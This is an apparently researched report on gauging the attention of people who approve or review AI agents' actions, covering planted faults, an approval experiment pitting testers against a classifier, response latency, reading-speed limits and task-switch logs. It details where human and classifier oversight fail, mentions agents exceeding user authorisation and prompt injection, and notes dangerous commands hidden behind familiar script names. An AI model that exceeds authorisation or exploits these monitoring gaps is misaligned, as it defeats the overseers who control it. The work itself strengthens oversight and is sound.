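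Hit rates on planted images were also higher than in the covert tests, probably because some of the images are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers judged 600 planted images from their own airport and found 34% of them unrealistic, either because the picture looked wrong or because no terrorist would hide a weapon there. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and a gun might lie on top of a small purse. The problem was far more common when the system added a weapon to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

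Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that scores on planted images can still be used to compare officers, citing earlier evidence that officers with higher scores also do better in a certification test of threat detection. But an officer who finds 90% of planted weapons will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

Airports usually can't calculate a matching false-alarm rate. Officers reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system can't tell these rejections from mistaken suspicions of a weapon. Without that rate, a high score could mean that an officer distinguishes weapons well or stops nearly every bag. One solution is to show officers complete X-ray pictures of stored bags, some with a weapon and some without, and count how often they stop the harmless ones. This works only where officers can't see the real bag. A company that supervises AI agents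 could similarly plant unusual but harmless requests among the dangerous ones.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest published test of this kind on approving an agent's commands is the August 2026 experiment in which few testers refused a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so a tester could approve it without causing harm.

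Anthropic then ran the same commands past the classifier behind its automatic check. The testers caught 143 of them (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The company also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
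| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would also have added little as a second line of defence. They caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89%. People who saw only a few doubtful requests might read them more carefully than testers who answered a long series, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

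Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track how each person changed. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start, unless Anthropic chose when to show the command at random and everyone's session was equally long. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers saw the command that late. If there were 100, five refusals would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

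Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The coding project was also artificial, which could have biased the results in either direction. Testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Nobody can calculate the testers' d' without their false-alarm rate. A system that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands, but the classifier probably didn't get its high score that way. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

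That evaluation also included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The 1,053-person experiment is consistent with this, because it measured what paid testers did when requests kept coming, and a careful person with a reason to read them might do far better.

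Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims that the automatic check resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

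### The choice of faults affects the score

Players of the browser game caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The players were probably no better at judging commands, but the game told them to expect threats, and one command in three was a threat. Players also chose to take part, and a typical game lasted only about ten commands.

Players also refused many harmless commands. According to scalex.dev, they blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which developers do routinely, and 59% of requests to download packages from a company's internal server. While 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

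The type of threat made a big difference:

| Type of command | Share of threats that players missed |
| --- | --- |
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Making a lasting change, such as adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players most often missed "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. This command runs whatever script the project stores under the name "analyze". In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and players could see its text in the agent's history just above the prompt. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran unknown code.

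A company could therefore report a catch rate of 88% for the same people if it planted destructive commands, or 48% if it planted threats behind familiar script names. The 48% figure would be more useful if the company's agents often run scripts they have just edited. Planted faults should resemble the ones the company is worried about, including those a supervisor can find only by looking beyond the prompt. For the same reason, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large collection of planted items that represents what airport officers have to find.

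### How planting changes the job

Planting faults makes faults more common, and people then catch a larger share of them. The earlier supervisor with a d' of 2.1 flags about as many actions as there are faults. When one action in 1,000 is faulty, this supervisor catches about 15% of the faults. Planting faults in another 2.9% of actions, the rate at Buser's airport, makes faults 30 times as common. If the supervisor adjusts to the new rate, they will flag about 30 actions in 1,000 and catch roughly 48% of the faults, whether planted or real. About half of the flagged actions will be harmless.

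If the planting is permanent, this is an improvement, and the 48% describes how the supervisor actually works. But if the company plants faults for a week to estimate what happens in an ordinary week, the estimate could be three times too high, though real people won't adjust so exactly or so quickly. Anthropic's vendor avoided most of this problem by planting only one command in each session, but that yields almost no information about any one tester.

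Supervisors can also learn to recognise planted cases. Officers who know what a badly placed image looks like may start searching for bad placement instead of weapons. A planted command is even harder to disguise, because an agent's actions normally follow from what it has just done. If an agent that is fixing a typing error asks to delete a database, the supervisor may suspect a test. Better planted cases would change one detail of a request the agent really made, such as the folder.

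Feedback can also mislead officers. When an officer flags a bag and the system reports no planted image, the officer may conclude that the bag is safe, although it could contain a real weapon. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to continue covert tests, which remind officers that not every threat comes from the computer. A supervisor of AI agents who only finds planted faults could similarly start to treat every suspicious request as an exercise.

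Planting test cases is simplest when supervisors approve actions in advance, because the system can discard the planted request whatever the answer. When supervisors review finished work, someone has to put a fault into the code and make sure to remove it, even if the reviewer accepts it. When an agent acts without asking for approval, the display would have to show an action that never happened, and a supervisor who stepped in would interrupt real work needlessly.

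It matters less if supervisors know about the planted tests than if they know about most proxies. Supervisors who know that the company times their answers can wait before clicking, but they can do well on realistic planted faults only by finding them.

### How many planted cases are enough?

Twenty planted cases may seem like a fair test of one person, but they say little. A supervisor who catches 16 has a measured hit rate of 80%, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. In other words, the result fits someone who misses two faults in five as well as someone who misses one in twelve. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows for a supervisor who handles 200 requests a day, 2% of them planted:

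| Planted cases | Caught | 95% interval for the true hit rate | Working days needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 5 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 25 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 100 |

Planting fewer cases would disturb the work less but take longer. At one planted case in 1,000, collecting 100 would take 500 working days. Planting many more would be faster, but the job would no longer resemble the real one.

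Even four planted cases a day are too few to show whether a particular supervisor is losing concentration on a given afternoon. Distinguishing a hit rate of 80% in the morning from 60% in the afternoon takes about 80 cases from each period, or 40 working days. By then the company may know only that this person usually does worse in the afternoon.

Planted cases are therefore most useful for testing proxies that give a reading every few minutes. Fifty such supervisors would see 4,000 planted cases in 20 working days and, at a hit rate of 80%, miss 800 of them. That is enough to check whether the same person, handling the same kind of request, misses cases more often after a quick approval or late in a shift than at other times. The company should choose its warning threshold on one part of the data and test it on another, because a threshold tends to look better on the data used to set it.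 It should repeat the check after supervisors have learned what it records, because some will have changed how they click.

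## Response latency and review time

An approval log records the time of each request and answer, so response speed is one of the easiest proxies for an organisation to obtain. It is also easy to misread, partly because "response time" can refer to three different quantities.

| Quantity | Usual length | What happens in that time | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction time to a simple signal | Under a second | The person notices the signal and presses a button | Alertness, or how much capacity is left over from other work |
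| Time to answer a request | Seconds or minutes | The person notices the request, perhaps reads it, decides and clicks | Whether there was time to read it |
| Time spent reviewing a piece of work | Minutes or hours | The person reads, runs tests, compares files, perhaps goes to lunch | How much of the work the person could have examined |

A tired person might react to a light a tenth of a second later than a rested one. Nobody could detect that difference in a 20-second approval, because the length of the request affects the time far more. Researchers need a separate, very simple task to measure alertness through speed.

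### Reaction time and alertness

The usual test of response latency is the psychomotor vigilance task, or PVT. The person watches a red box on a screen for ten minutes. A millisecond counter appears in the box at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible to stop it. A response that takes 500 milliseconds or more is a lapse. Pressing when there is no counter, or within 100 milliseconds of its appearance, is a false start. The task requires so little skill that practice and ability hardly affect the score.

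Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, compared ten ways of scoring the PVT. They tested 31 people who stayed awake for 33 hours and 43 who had only four hours in bed on each of five nights. They calculated an effect size for each score by dividing the average change within a person by the spread of those changes. Scores that used lapses or response speed had effect sizes of 1.59 to 1.94 after the sleepless night and 0.88 to 1.21 after the short nights. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 94% to 97% of people got worse after the sleepless night and 81% to 89% after the short nights. These results average several tests per person, so a single test would separate tired people from rested ones less well.

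The mean and median response times did worse than the lapse and speed scores. Basner and Dinges favour an explanation called state instability, in which an involuntary drive to fall asleep competes with the effort to stay awake, and the balance between them can shift from moment to moment. A sleepy person therefore gives many nearly normal responses with long delays scattered among them. The person may actually be asleep during these delays. According to *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, the eyes are 95% likely to be closed during a response of more than three seconds, and more than 95% likely to be open during one of less than half a second.

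The mean response time can't distinguish one such delay from a general slowing. If someone gives 100 responses of 300 milliseconds each, the mean is 300 milliseconds. It rises to 397 milliseconds if one response takes 10 seconds instead, or if every response slows by about a third. Counting lapses separates the two cases, because only the first contains a lapse. Averaging speeds (one divided by the response time) also separates them. The average speed is normally 3.33 responses per second, and it falls to 3.30 with the single long delay and 2.52 with the general slowing.

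Typical response times are sometimes more informative than the slowest ones. In *Novel Measures to Assess the Effects of Partial Sleep Deprivation*, partial sleep loss raised the mean response time from 336 to 375 milliseconds, and the effect was larger for the mean (1.03) and the median (1.23) than for lapses (0.80). Mild sleep loss may slow most responses a little before it causes many long delays, so a record of every response time is more useful than a count of lapses alone.

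The PVT has a good record as a test of alertness. Basner and Dinges cite retest reliabilities above 0.8 for lapses and other main scores. It is less clear that PVT scores predict how well people do other work. In *Performance on the Robotics On-Board Trainer (ROBoT-r) Spaceflight Simulation*, people's PVT scores got worse the longer they stayed awake, but none of the scores was significantly related to their performance on the simulator. People who rated themselves sleepier even had a slightly higher share of successful captures.

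The test also takes the supervisor away from the job. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* makes this objection about controllers, who can't spend several minutes watching a box while aircraft are in the air. One answer is a shorter test. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, had air ambulance crews give themselves a three-minute version at various points in their duty schedule, with 12 errors as the threshold for failing. But Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues (2022), in *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity*, gave both versions to 83 adults during sleep loss and recovery and found that the short one did not agree well enough with the long one. Either version could help a company decide whether someone should start a shift, but neither can show that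 the person's mind wandered at a particular moment during it.

### Reaction time and spare capacity

The detection response task is a standard second task that researchers add to a person's main work to measure spare capacity. While doing the main work, the person presses a button whenever a light comes on or a small motor buzzes against the skin, which happens every three to five seconds. Slower responses and more missed signals suggest less spare capacity. The international standard ISO 17488 sets out the method for use in driving.

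Raw response times mean little without a comparison. *Detection-Response Task* explains that researchers run the test with and without the task whose load they want to measure, and count any response between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds as a hit. Suppose a supervisor responds to the buzz in 350 milliseconds while watching one agent and in 500 while watching three, and the hit rate falls from 98% to 90%. Watching three agents evidently leaves the supervisor less attention to spare, but the extra 150 milliseconds can't be converted into a percentage of capacity.

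Researchers who study drivers trust this test enough to judge other measures against it. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* uses it as the reference for load that rises and falls within a single task, and *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* describes it as very sensitive to changes in a driver's workload. The test also adds a little load. A buzz every four seconds on average would mean 7,200 buzzes in an eight-hour shift, so the test is better suited to a short trial comparing two ways to organise the work than to daily use.

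A more serious difficulty, particularly with supervisors, is that people answer slowly both when they have too much to do and when they have too little, as Biondi (2024) points out in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*. When drivers of partly automated cars answered the buzz more slowly, his team concluded that they were underloaded and losing vigilance. Other researchers found the same slowing in automated driving and concluded that watching the automation had increased the drivers' workload. Another group also recorded brain activity, saw more of a rhythm that usually accompanies relaxation, and concluded that the drivers were drowsy.

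Researchers have not settled whether the slowing occurs. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* found no difference between manual and partly automated driving on real roads. However, drivers caught about 95% or more of the buzzes, so the hit rate could not have differed much.

Biondi recommends considering the task and the person's experience and collecting other evidence, including evidence that could disprove the favoured explanation. For someone who supervises agents, the obvious first check is how busy they were at the time. Slow answers suggest overload if six requests were waiting, but underload if nothing had happened for an hour.

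### Slow and hurried takeovers

Taking over from an automated car requires judgement, unlike reacting to a buzz. Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, the average across those studies was 2.72 seconds, with individual results from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

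Some of the slowness came from distraction. Drivers with a phone or another device in their hands took 3.61 seconds on average to respond, compared with 2.54 for the rest. Drivers also took longer when they had more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 in situations with no urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a difference between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and sits up properly first. This may also be why age had no clear effect within studies, even though simple reactions slow with age. Some of these studies compared people of about 20 with people of about 70.

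A slow takeover can come from a distracted driver or a careful one, and a fast takeover isn't necessarily good. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers under time pressure or heavy workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes an experiment in which drivers had three, four or five seconds to take over. Their reaction times did not differ, but they handled the car more roughly with three or four seconds than with five. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers in a simulator reacted in 3.12 seconds on average. The gap to the car in front did not significantly affect their reaction time, but it did affect how long they needed to get the car under control.

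Liang and colleagues looked at how much time researchers recommend giving drivers to take over. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time was 6.00 seconds longer. Most of the recommended time was for what drivers do after they first touch the controls. Similarly, after stopping an agent, a supervisor still has to find out what it has done.

Averages can also mislead because crashes depend on the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues note that the studies' averages left out drivers who never responded, since they had no takeover time. A company makes the same mistake with approval times if it drops the requests that nobody answered, and its figures will then look best on the days when supervisors were least available.

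### Why quick and slow approvals are both ambiguous

Suppose a request arrives at 14:00, while the supervisor is at lunch. She opens it at 14:30 and approves it five seconds later. Her response latency is half an hour, but she spent at most five seconds reading the request. If the log records only when the request arrived and when she answered, a careless approval will look like a long deliberation. The log also needs to record when the request first appeared on her screen.

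Takeover studies also define their measures inconsistently. Liang and colleagues found that different papers call the same measure "takeover time" or "reaction time", and that some researchers stop timing when the hands return to the wheel, while others wait for a deliberate movement of the wheel or brake.

Even when review time is measured correctly, longer times don't consistently indicate better review, and they have more possible explanations than very short ones. A supervisor who took five minutes over a request may have checked every file it mentions, struggled to follow it, had several other requests open, or stepped away.

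This makes it risky to look for a simple correlation between speed and missed faults. Suppose a company plants faults in some of the requests its supervisors review. The supervisors miss 60% of the faults when they answer within 10 seconds, 20% when they take between 10 seconds and two minutes, and 60% when they take longer. If the fastest and slowest bands contain the same number of answers, the correlation between time band and misses is zero, even though response time is a strong clue to whether the supervisor caught the fault. The company would find this pattern only by comparing the miss rates in each band.

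Hard requests also make response times difficult to interpret, because they take longer to review and their faults are harder to spot. A high miss rate among slow answers may be due more to the difficulty of the requests than to the people who answered them.

### What reading speed rules out

Some approvals are too fast for the supervisor to have read the request. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that rate, a 480-word plan takes about two minutes to read, and a supervisor who approves it five seconds after it appears has had time to read about 20 words.

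The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact reading speed. Reading 480 words in five seconds would require 5,760 words a minute, and Brysbaert cites a review which found that people can't read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. An approval after 100 seconds is less clear, because it would require 288 words a minute and most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300. Brysbaert also gives the speeds that the reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed for skimming and scanning.

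| Way of reading | Words a minute | Time for 480 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 2 min 45 s |
| Average | 240 | 2 min |
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 1 min 36 s |
| Skimming for ideas (Carver) | 450 | 1 min 4 s |
| Scanning for particular words (Carver) | 650 | 44 s |
| Limit for reading with understanding | 1,000 | 29 s |

A company that used two minutes as its cut-off would wrongly accuse many fast readers of not reading the plan. It would be safer to say that anyone who approves the plan in under 29 seconds has not read all of it, and that anyone who takes between 29 and 96 seconds has probably skimmed. Brysbaert, however, doubts that Carver's speeds are separate "gears" and finds evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning. These limits should apply only to approvals, because a supervisor can properly refuse a plan after its first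 sentence. Taking longer than 96 seconds doesn't show that a supervisor read the plan, since it may have been on the screen unread.

Some sound approvals also fall below the limit. If today's plan repeats yesterday's with 12 words changed, and the software highlights them, the supervisor needs three seconds to read them. If a plan has a standard layout and the only serious risk is in the line that lists the files it will delete, an experienced supervisor may go straight to that line. Some tools display a plan while the agent is still writing it, so the supervisor may have finished reading by the time the approval button appears.

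The limit excludes almost nothing when requests are short. A six-word command takes a second and a half to read, so Ana, Ben and Chloe, who each approved one in two seconds, had time to read theirs. The limit is harder to apply to code because Brysbaert's speeds are for prose, and a line of code may take anywhere from a moment to 15 minutes to understand.

When supervisors review finished work, comparing the total amount of reading with the time available works better than timing each item. If a reviewer accepts 40 reports of 480 words in an hour, reading all 19,200 words at 300 words a minute would take 64 minutes, even with no time to think. Leaving a document open over lunch can inflate the review time recorded for that document, but it doesn't change the total number of words or the length of the hour.

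### Comparing people with themselves

Unless an approval is impossibly fast or takes all afternoon, its response time has to be compared with what is normal for that person. This is true even of the PVT, in which people simply press a button. In *Positive Effects of Mindfulness-Based Training on Energy Maintenance*, 13 of 36 nurses had so many responses over 500 milliseconds that the researchers would normally have excluded them. The nurses were slow in general, rather than normally quick with occasional slow responses. The researchers instead set each nurse's limit at two standard deviations above that nurse's own median. The limits averaged about 711 milliseconds. In *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers*, the volunteers almost never took as long as 500 milliseconds, so the researchers counted a lapse whenever someone was more than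 two standard deviations slower than their own mean.

The data used to set the limit affect how many lapses are counted. The researchers set the nurses' limits from the first session and applied them to both sessions. The ultrasound study pooled all of a volunteer's responses, so a bad session raises the limit and some of its lapses go uncounted. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* avoids this problem by subtracting each man's lapses on a rested day from his lapses after several nights of short sleep.

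A company could do much the same with approvals. On days when a supervisor is rested, it would first record how long they take to review one kind of item, such as plans of 400 to 560 words that change a live system. Because a few answers always take very long, the median summarizes the times better than the mean, and ratios work better than differences in seconds.

Suppose Chloe and Ana each approve a 480-word plan in 20 seconds. Chloe usually takes 45 to 180 seconds on such plans, with a median of 90, while Ana usually takes 15 to 60, with a median of 30. Twenty seconds is therefore ordinary for Ana but far too fast for Chloe.

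Ana's median should worry the company more than Chloe's one quick approval. Ana spends 30 seconds on 480 words, or 960 words a minute, so she has probably never read these plans in full. A personal baseline detects only changes in a supervisor's behavior, so it won't flag someone who has always skimmed. The company also needs to apply the reading limit and plant faults in some plans to find out whether Ana notices them when she skims.

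Items are easy to match by length but harder to match by difficulty. When several supervisors review the same item, their review times can help show how difficult it is. If three supervisors each take twice their usual time on a plan, the plan is probably hard, and a fourth who takes only their usual time may have rushed. Planted cases are convenient for this comparison because the company can show everyone the same one. The comparison fails if all the supervisors skim, because the plan will then look easy.

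Baselines also go out of date. If Chloe's median review time falls from 90 seconds to 40 over three months, she may have learned what to look for, or she may have stopped checking carefully. Only her record on planted faults could show which.

### The train driver's pedal

Railways use pedals and handles to check that a driver is still responding. *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains* describes the traditional system in China, which requires the driver to press a pedal at least once every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, an alarm goes off, and if the driver still hasn't pressed the pedal after seven more seconds, the train brakes to a stop. Many other trains have a "dead man's pedal" or handle, which applies the brakes when the driver stops holding it in place.

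These devices protect passengers if a driver collapses, but the response is not immediate. If a driver lost consciousness just after pressing the Chinese pedal, the train would keep running for 37 seconds and, at 300 km/h, cover about three kilometres. The devices do much less when a driver is awake but inattentive. Pressing a pedal every 30 seconds means 960 presses in eight hours, and a movement repeated so often can become a habit that needs almost no attention. A driver could keep pressing while drowsy or daydreaming, and the train's record would show no missed presses. *A Preliminary Review of Fatigue Among Rail Staff* concludes that fatigue remains a serious risk despite these devices, and notes that tired drivers who are awake can still be inattentive or make bad decisions.

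The PVT also requires only a press, but it is much harder to do automatically than the pedal task, in which a press at any moment within the 30 seconds counts. PVT signals come at random times, and a press without a signal counts as an error, so tapping in a steady rhythm produces a poor score.

Approval prompts arrive at irregular times, so the supervisor has to notice them. But the answer is nearly always yes, so the supervisor can click "approve" automatically, the way a driver presses the pedal. Extra prompts to check that the supervisor is paying attention would make this worse, unless they included a question about a detail of the request, like one the manager of Ana, Ben and Chloe could ask.

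### Latency against the five conditions

Of the five conditions a proxy has to meet, latency best meets the one on timing. The system can measure how long an approval took as soon as the person clicks, before the agent acts, so it can hold a 480-word plan that someone approved in five seconds and show them a question about it before the agent proceeds. Takeover time meets this condition poorly, because nobody can measure it until the automation has already signaled that it needs help.

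The link from mental state to missed faults is strongest for very quick approvals of long, unfamiliar items, because a person can't catch a fault in a paragraph they had no time to read. The link is weaker for reaction tests, which track sleepiness well but did not predict performance on the robotic arm simulator. Slow answers have too many other causes to indicate any one state, and they become more useful only when the log also records whether the item was on the screen and how much else was waiting. Personal baselines can account for differences between people, but they require some weeks of data.

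Latency is least reliable once supervisors know it is being measured. They can easily fake a longer review by waiting before they approve, and questioning people who approve quickly makes this more likely. Reaction-time tests are harder to fake because nobody can react faster than they are capable of, although a sleepy person may manage to rouse themselves for a ten-minute test. If the system questions everyone who approves a long plan in under 29 seconds, supervisors will soon discover that 30 seconds is enough. Asking the same kind of question after a random share of slower approvals would give them less reason to wait.

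## Task switching, queues and alert counts

A supervisor may be slow to answer a request because they have just switched from another agent and need time to remember what this one is doing. The software that times the answer can usually record these switches too, so they are another easily collected proxy for workload. An organisation can also estimate workload without measuring the supervisor, by counting systems, waiting requests or alerts.

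### What a switch costs

In 1927, Jersild had people work through lists of numbers. Some lists required the same sum every time, such as adding 6, while mixed lists alternated between two, such as adding 6 and subtracting 3. Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues report in *Control and Interference in Task Switching* that people consistently take longer over mixed lists. The extra time may not come from switching, because people also have to keep two rules in mind during a mixed list.

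In 1995, Rogers and Monsell separated the effect of switching tasks from the effect of remembering two rules by having people do each task twice in a row. Participants judged twice whether a digit was odd or even, then twice whether a letter was a vowel or a consonant. They had to remember both rules throughout, but they were slower and made more errors on the first judgement after each change. This happened even though the order was predictable and the position on the screen showed which task was next. In longer predictable runs, usually only the first response is slow.

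People respond a fraction of a second more slowly when they have just switched tasks. In *The impact of food stimuli and fasting on cognitive control*, 110 people took an average of 606 milliseconds to respond when they repeated a digit task and 773 milliseconds when they had just switched to it. On a task involving food, which the researchers expected to be more motivating, they averaged 543 milliseconds when repeating and 610 milliseconds after switching.

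Warning people about a switch reduces the slowdown, but the review *Task switching* (2003) reports that it doesn't eliminate it. Letting people choose when to switch doesn't eliminate it either. People even slow down when an instruction to continue the same task interrupts them. A supervisor who reads a notification and goes back to the same agent may therefore lose a little time, although a log of agent sessions would contain no switch.

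Switching back to an easier task can impair performance more than switching to a harder one. In *The Random Soldier Kinematogram* (Mecheri, Gouasmi and colleagues, 2026), 30 civilians watched a crowd of 100 simulated soldiers and judged either the main direction of the orderly movement or the more common uniform colour. Direction was easier to judge, but switching to it impaired performance more than switching to colour. The researchers propose that people have to suppress the easier task while they do the harder one, and that lifting the suppression takes effort.

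These delays are too small to matter much by themselves. At 168 milliseconds each, 400 switches a day would delay a supervisor by 67 seconds. But participants in these experiments only had to recall a rule such as "odd or even", while a supervisor returning to an agent has to recall what they asked for, what the agent has tried and what it was about to do.

### Picking up where you left off

Resumption lag is the time between returning to an interrupted task and resuming work on it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe it as the main burden in the standard model of interruptions. They argue that leaving an agent adds another burden, because the agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment, so the person has to keep it in mind while doing the other task.

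People can also resume in the wrong place. In a 2014 experiment by Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, participants had to carry out a series of steps in order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled how often they lost their place afterwards, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Their response times changed less than their error rates. A reviewer who answers a quick question halfway through checking a change might skip the next check without noticing, and the resumption lag would look normal.

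Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers before building their ParallelPilot dashboard, and all of them said that running agents in parallel took effort to coordinate and monitor. One said that after concentrating on one window, they couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Another sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in a single session. Developers most often missed agents' questions and errors, which are also the signals that need an immediate response. Seven of the 14 kept text files of decisions and results so that they could regain context later.

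The 16 developers who later tested the dashboard reported similar trouble in their ordinary work. Before the test, 14 said switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 11 said they missed changes in an agent's status. Fifteen said they had difficulty reconstructing an agent's decisions, though nobody timed how long this took.

With the dashboard, participants' ratings of how much switching disrupted their focus fell from 4.50 to 2.69 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of constantly switching rather than making progress fell from 3.81 to 2.25, and ratings of noticing when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19. But some participants said that switching between sessions by hand had refreshed their memory of each agent's work, and one described relying on the dashboard as giving up an "internal representation". This may partly explain why participants felt no more in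 control with the dashboard.

If that is right, switching is partly how supervisors keep track of their agents, and a tool that removes it may leave them knowing less about the agents' work. The test can't show whether this happens, because each block of coding lasted only 20 minutes, which left participants little time to forget anything. The team also didn't measure how well participants understood the code or caught faults in it.

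### What a switching log records

The simplest way to log task switching is to count how often a window comes to the front. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, did this with two years of records, ending in October 2024, from the code editors of 800 developers. They counted a switch each time a developer returned to the editor from another program. The monthly count rose by about 6.4 each month among the 400 developers who had taken up the editor's AI assistant, and fell by about 7.6 each month among the 400 who never used it.

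Over two years, the rise adds up to roughly 150 more returns a month, or about seven more each working day. Yet 53% of the 62 developers in a separate survey thought AI tools had not changed how often they switched context. The survey covered different people and asked about switching between tasks or trains of thought, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. For example, a developer who looks up an error message in a browser and comes back has switched windows while working on the same task.

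A log of agent sessions is more relevant to an organisation because it can record which agent the supervisor opened and for how long. Pu and colleagues kept such a log while 16 people used AI to make videos or web tools. With the ordinary interface, participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits, which typically lasted a little over a minute. When the page also had a side chat where they could ask about the agent's work and plan the next step, they left during 7 of 63 waits.

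Leaving the tab was a poor sign of whether someone was still thinking about the task. One participant used a phone so that the agent's page would stay in view. Two others opened new tabs to work on details of their own video, such as a logo. The log would count the phone user as present and the other two as away.

Participants switched less with the side chat but reported more mental demand, so switching would have been a misleading measure of their load. They felt less fragmented, with a median rating of 3 instead of 6 out of 7. But their median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5, partly because they had to interpret the side chat's suggestions and relate them to what the agent was doing.

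Window logs don't record shifts of gaze between panels that are visible at the same time. Ten of the 14 developers in the ParallelPilot interviews arranged their screens so that they could see every session at once, while the other four gave each agent a full screen and swapped between them. A window log would record frequent checks by those four and almost none by the ten, even if all of them looked equally often. Recording the glances requires an eye tracker, and a glance at a panel doesn't show that the person took in what was on it.

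### The same count with opposite meanings

Someone who supervises several agents has to switch between them, and the right number of switches depends on how long each agent can safely run without a check. If three agents each need a check every ten minutes, that makes 18 checks an hour, and a supervisor who switches only four times an hour is probably neglecting at least one of them. Ninety switches an hour could mean that the supervisor has lost track and keeps hunting for the right window, or that all three agents are asking questions.

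A plausible count can still miss a problem. Chloe and Ben each supervise agents A, B and C from 14:00 to 14:36, and each person's log contains 12 switches.

| | Chloe | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of visits | A, B, C, then round again | A and B alternately, then B until the end |
| Time between switches | 3 minutes | 20 seconds, until 14:03:40 |
| Visits to A, B and C | 4, 4 and 4 | 6, 6 and 0 |
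| Longest time without seeing an agent | 6 minutes | 36 minutes |

Judging by their logs, Chloe may have been making regular rounds, while Ben may have kept losing track of what he was doing as he switched between two agents, then given up or got stuck, leaving agent C unwatched. Only the order and length of the visits show this difference.

But these logs don't prove that Chloe is supervising well or that Ben isn't. Chloe may have been switching between agents out of habit without reading anything. Ben may have spent the first four minutes comparing two versions of the same code, and agent C may have been running a long test that needed nobody. The logs would be more useful if they also recorded what the agents were doing. For example, if C asked a question at 14:05 and was still waiting for an answer at 14:36, Ben missed something that needed his attention.

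For this reason, the longest time each agent went unseen is more useful than the number of switches. The company can compare that time with how long the agent could safely have been left and how long its questions went unanswered. The company would still need to plant faults to find out whether supervisors who make regular rounds catch more of them.

### Measuring the queue instead of the person

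Workload can be estimated from the work itself before the supervisor does anything, without a questionnaire or sensor. The number of agents is the easiest figure to get, but one agent that asks a question every five minutes is more work to supervise than three that run all morning without asking any.

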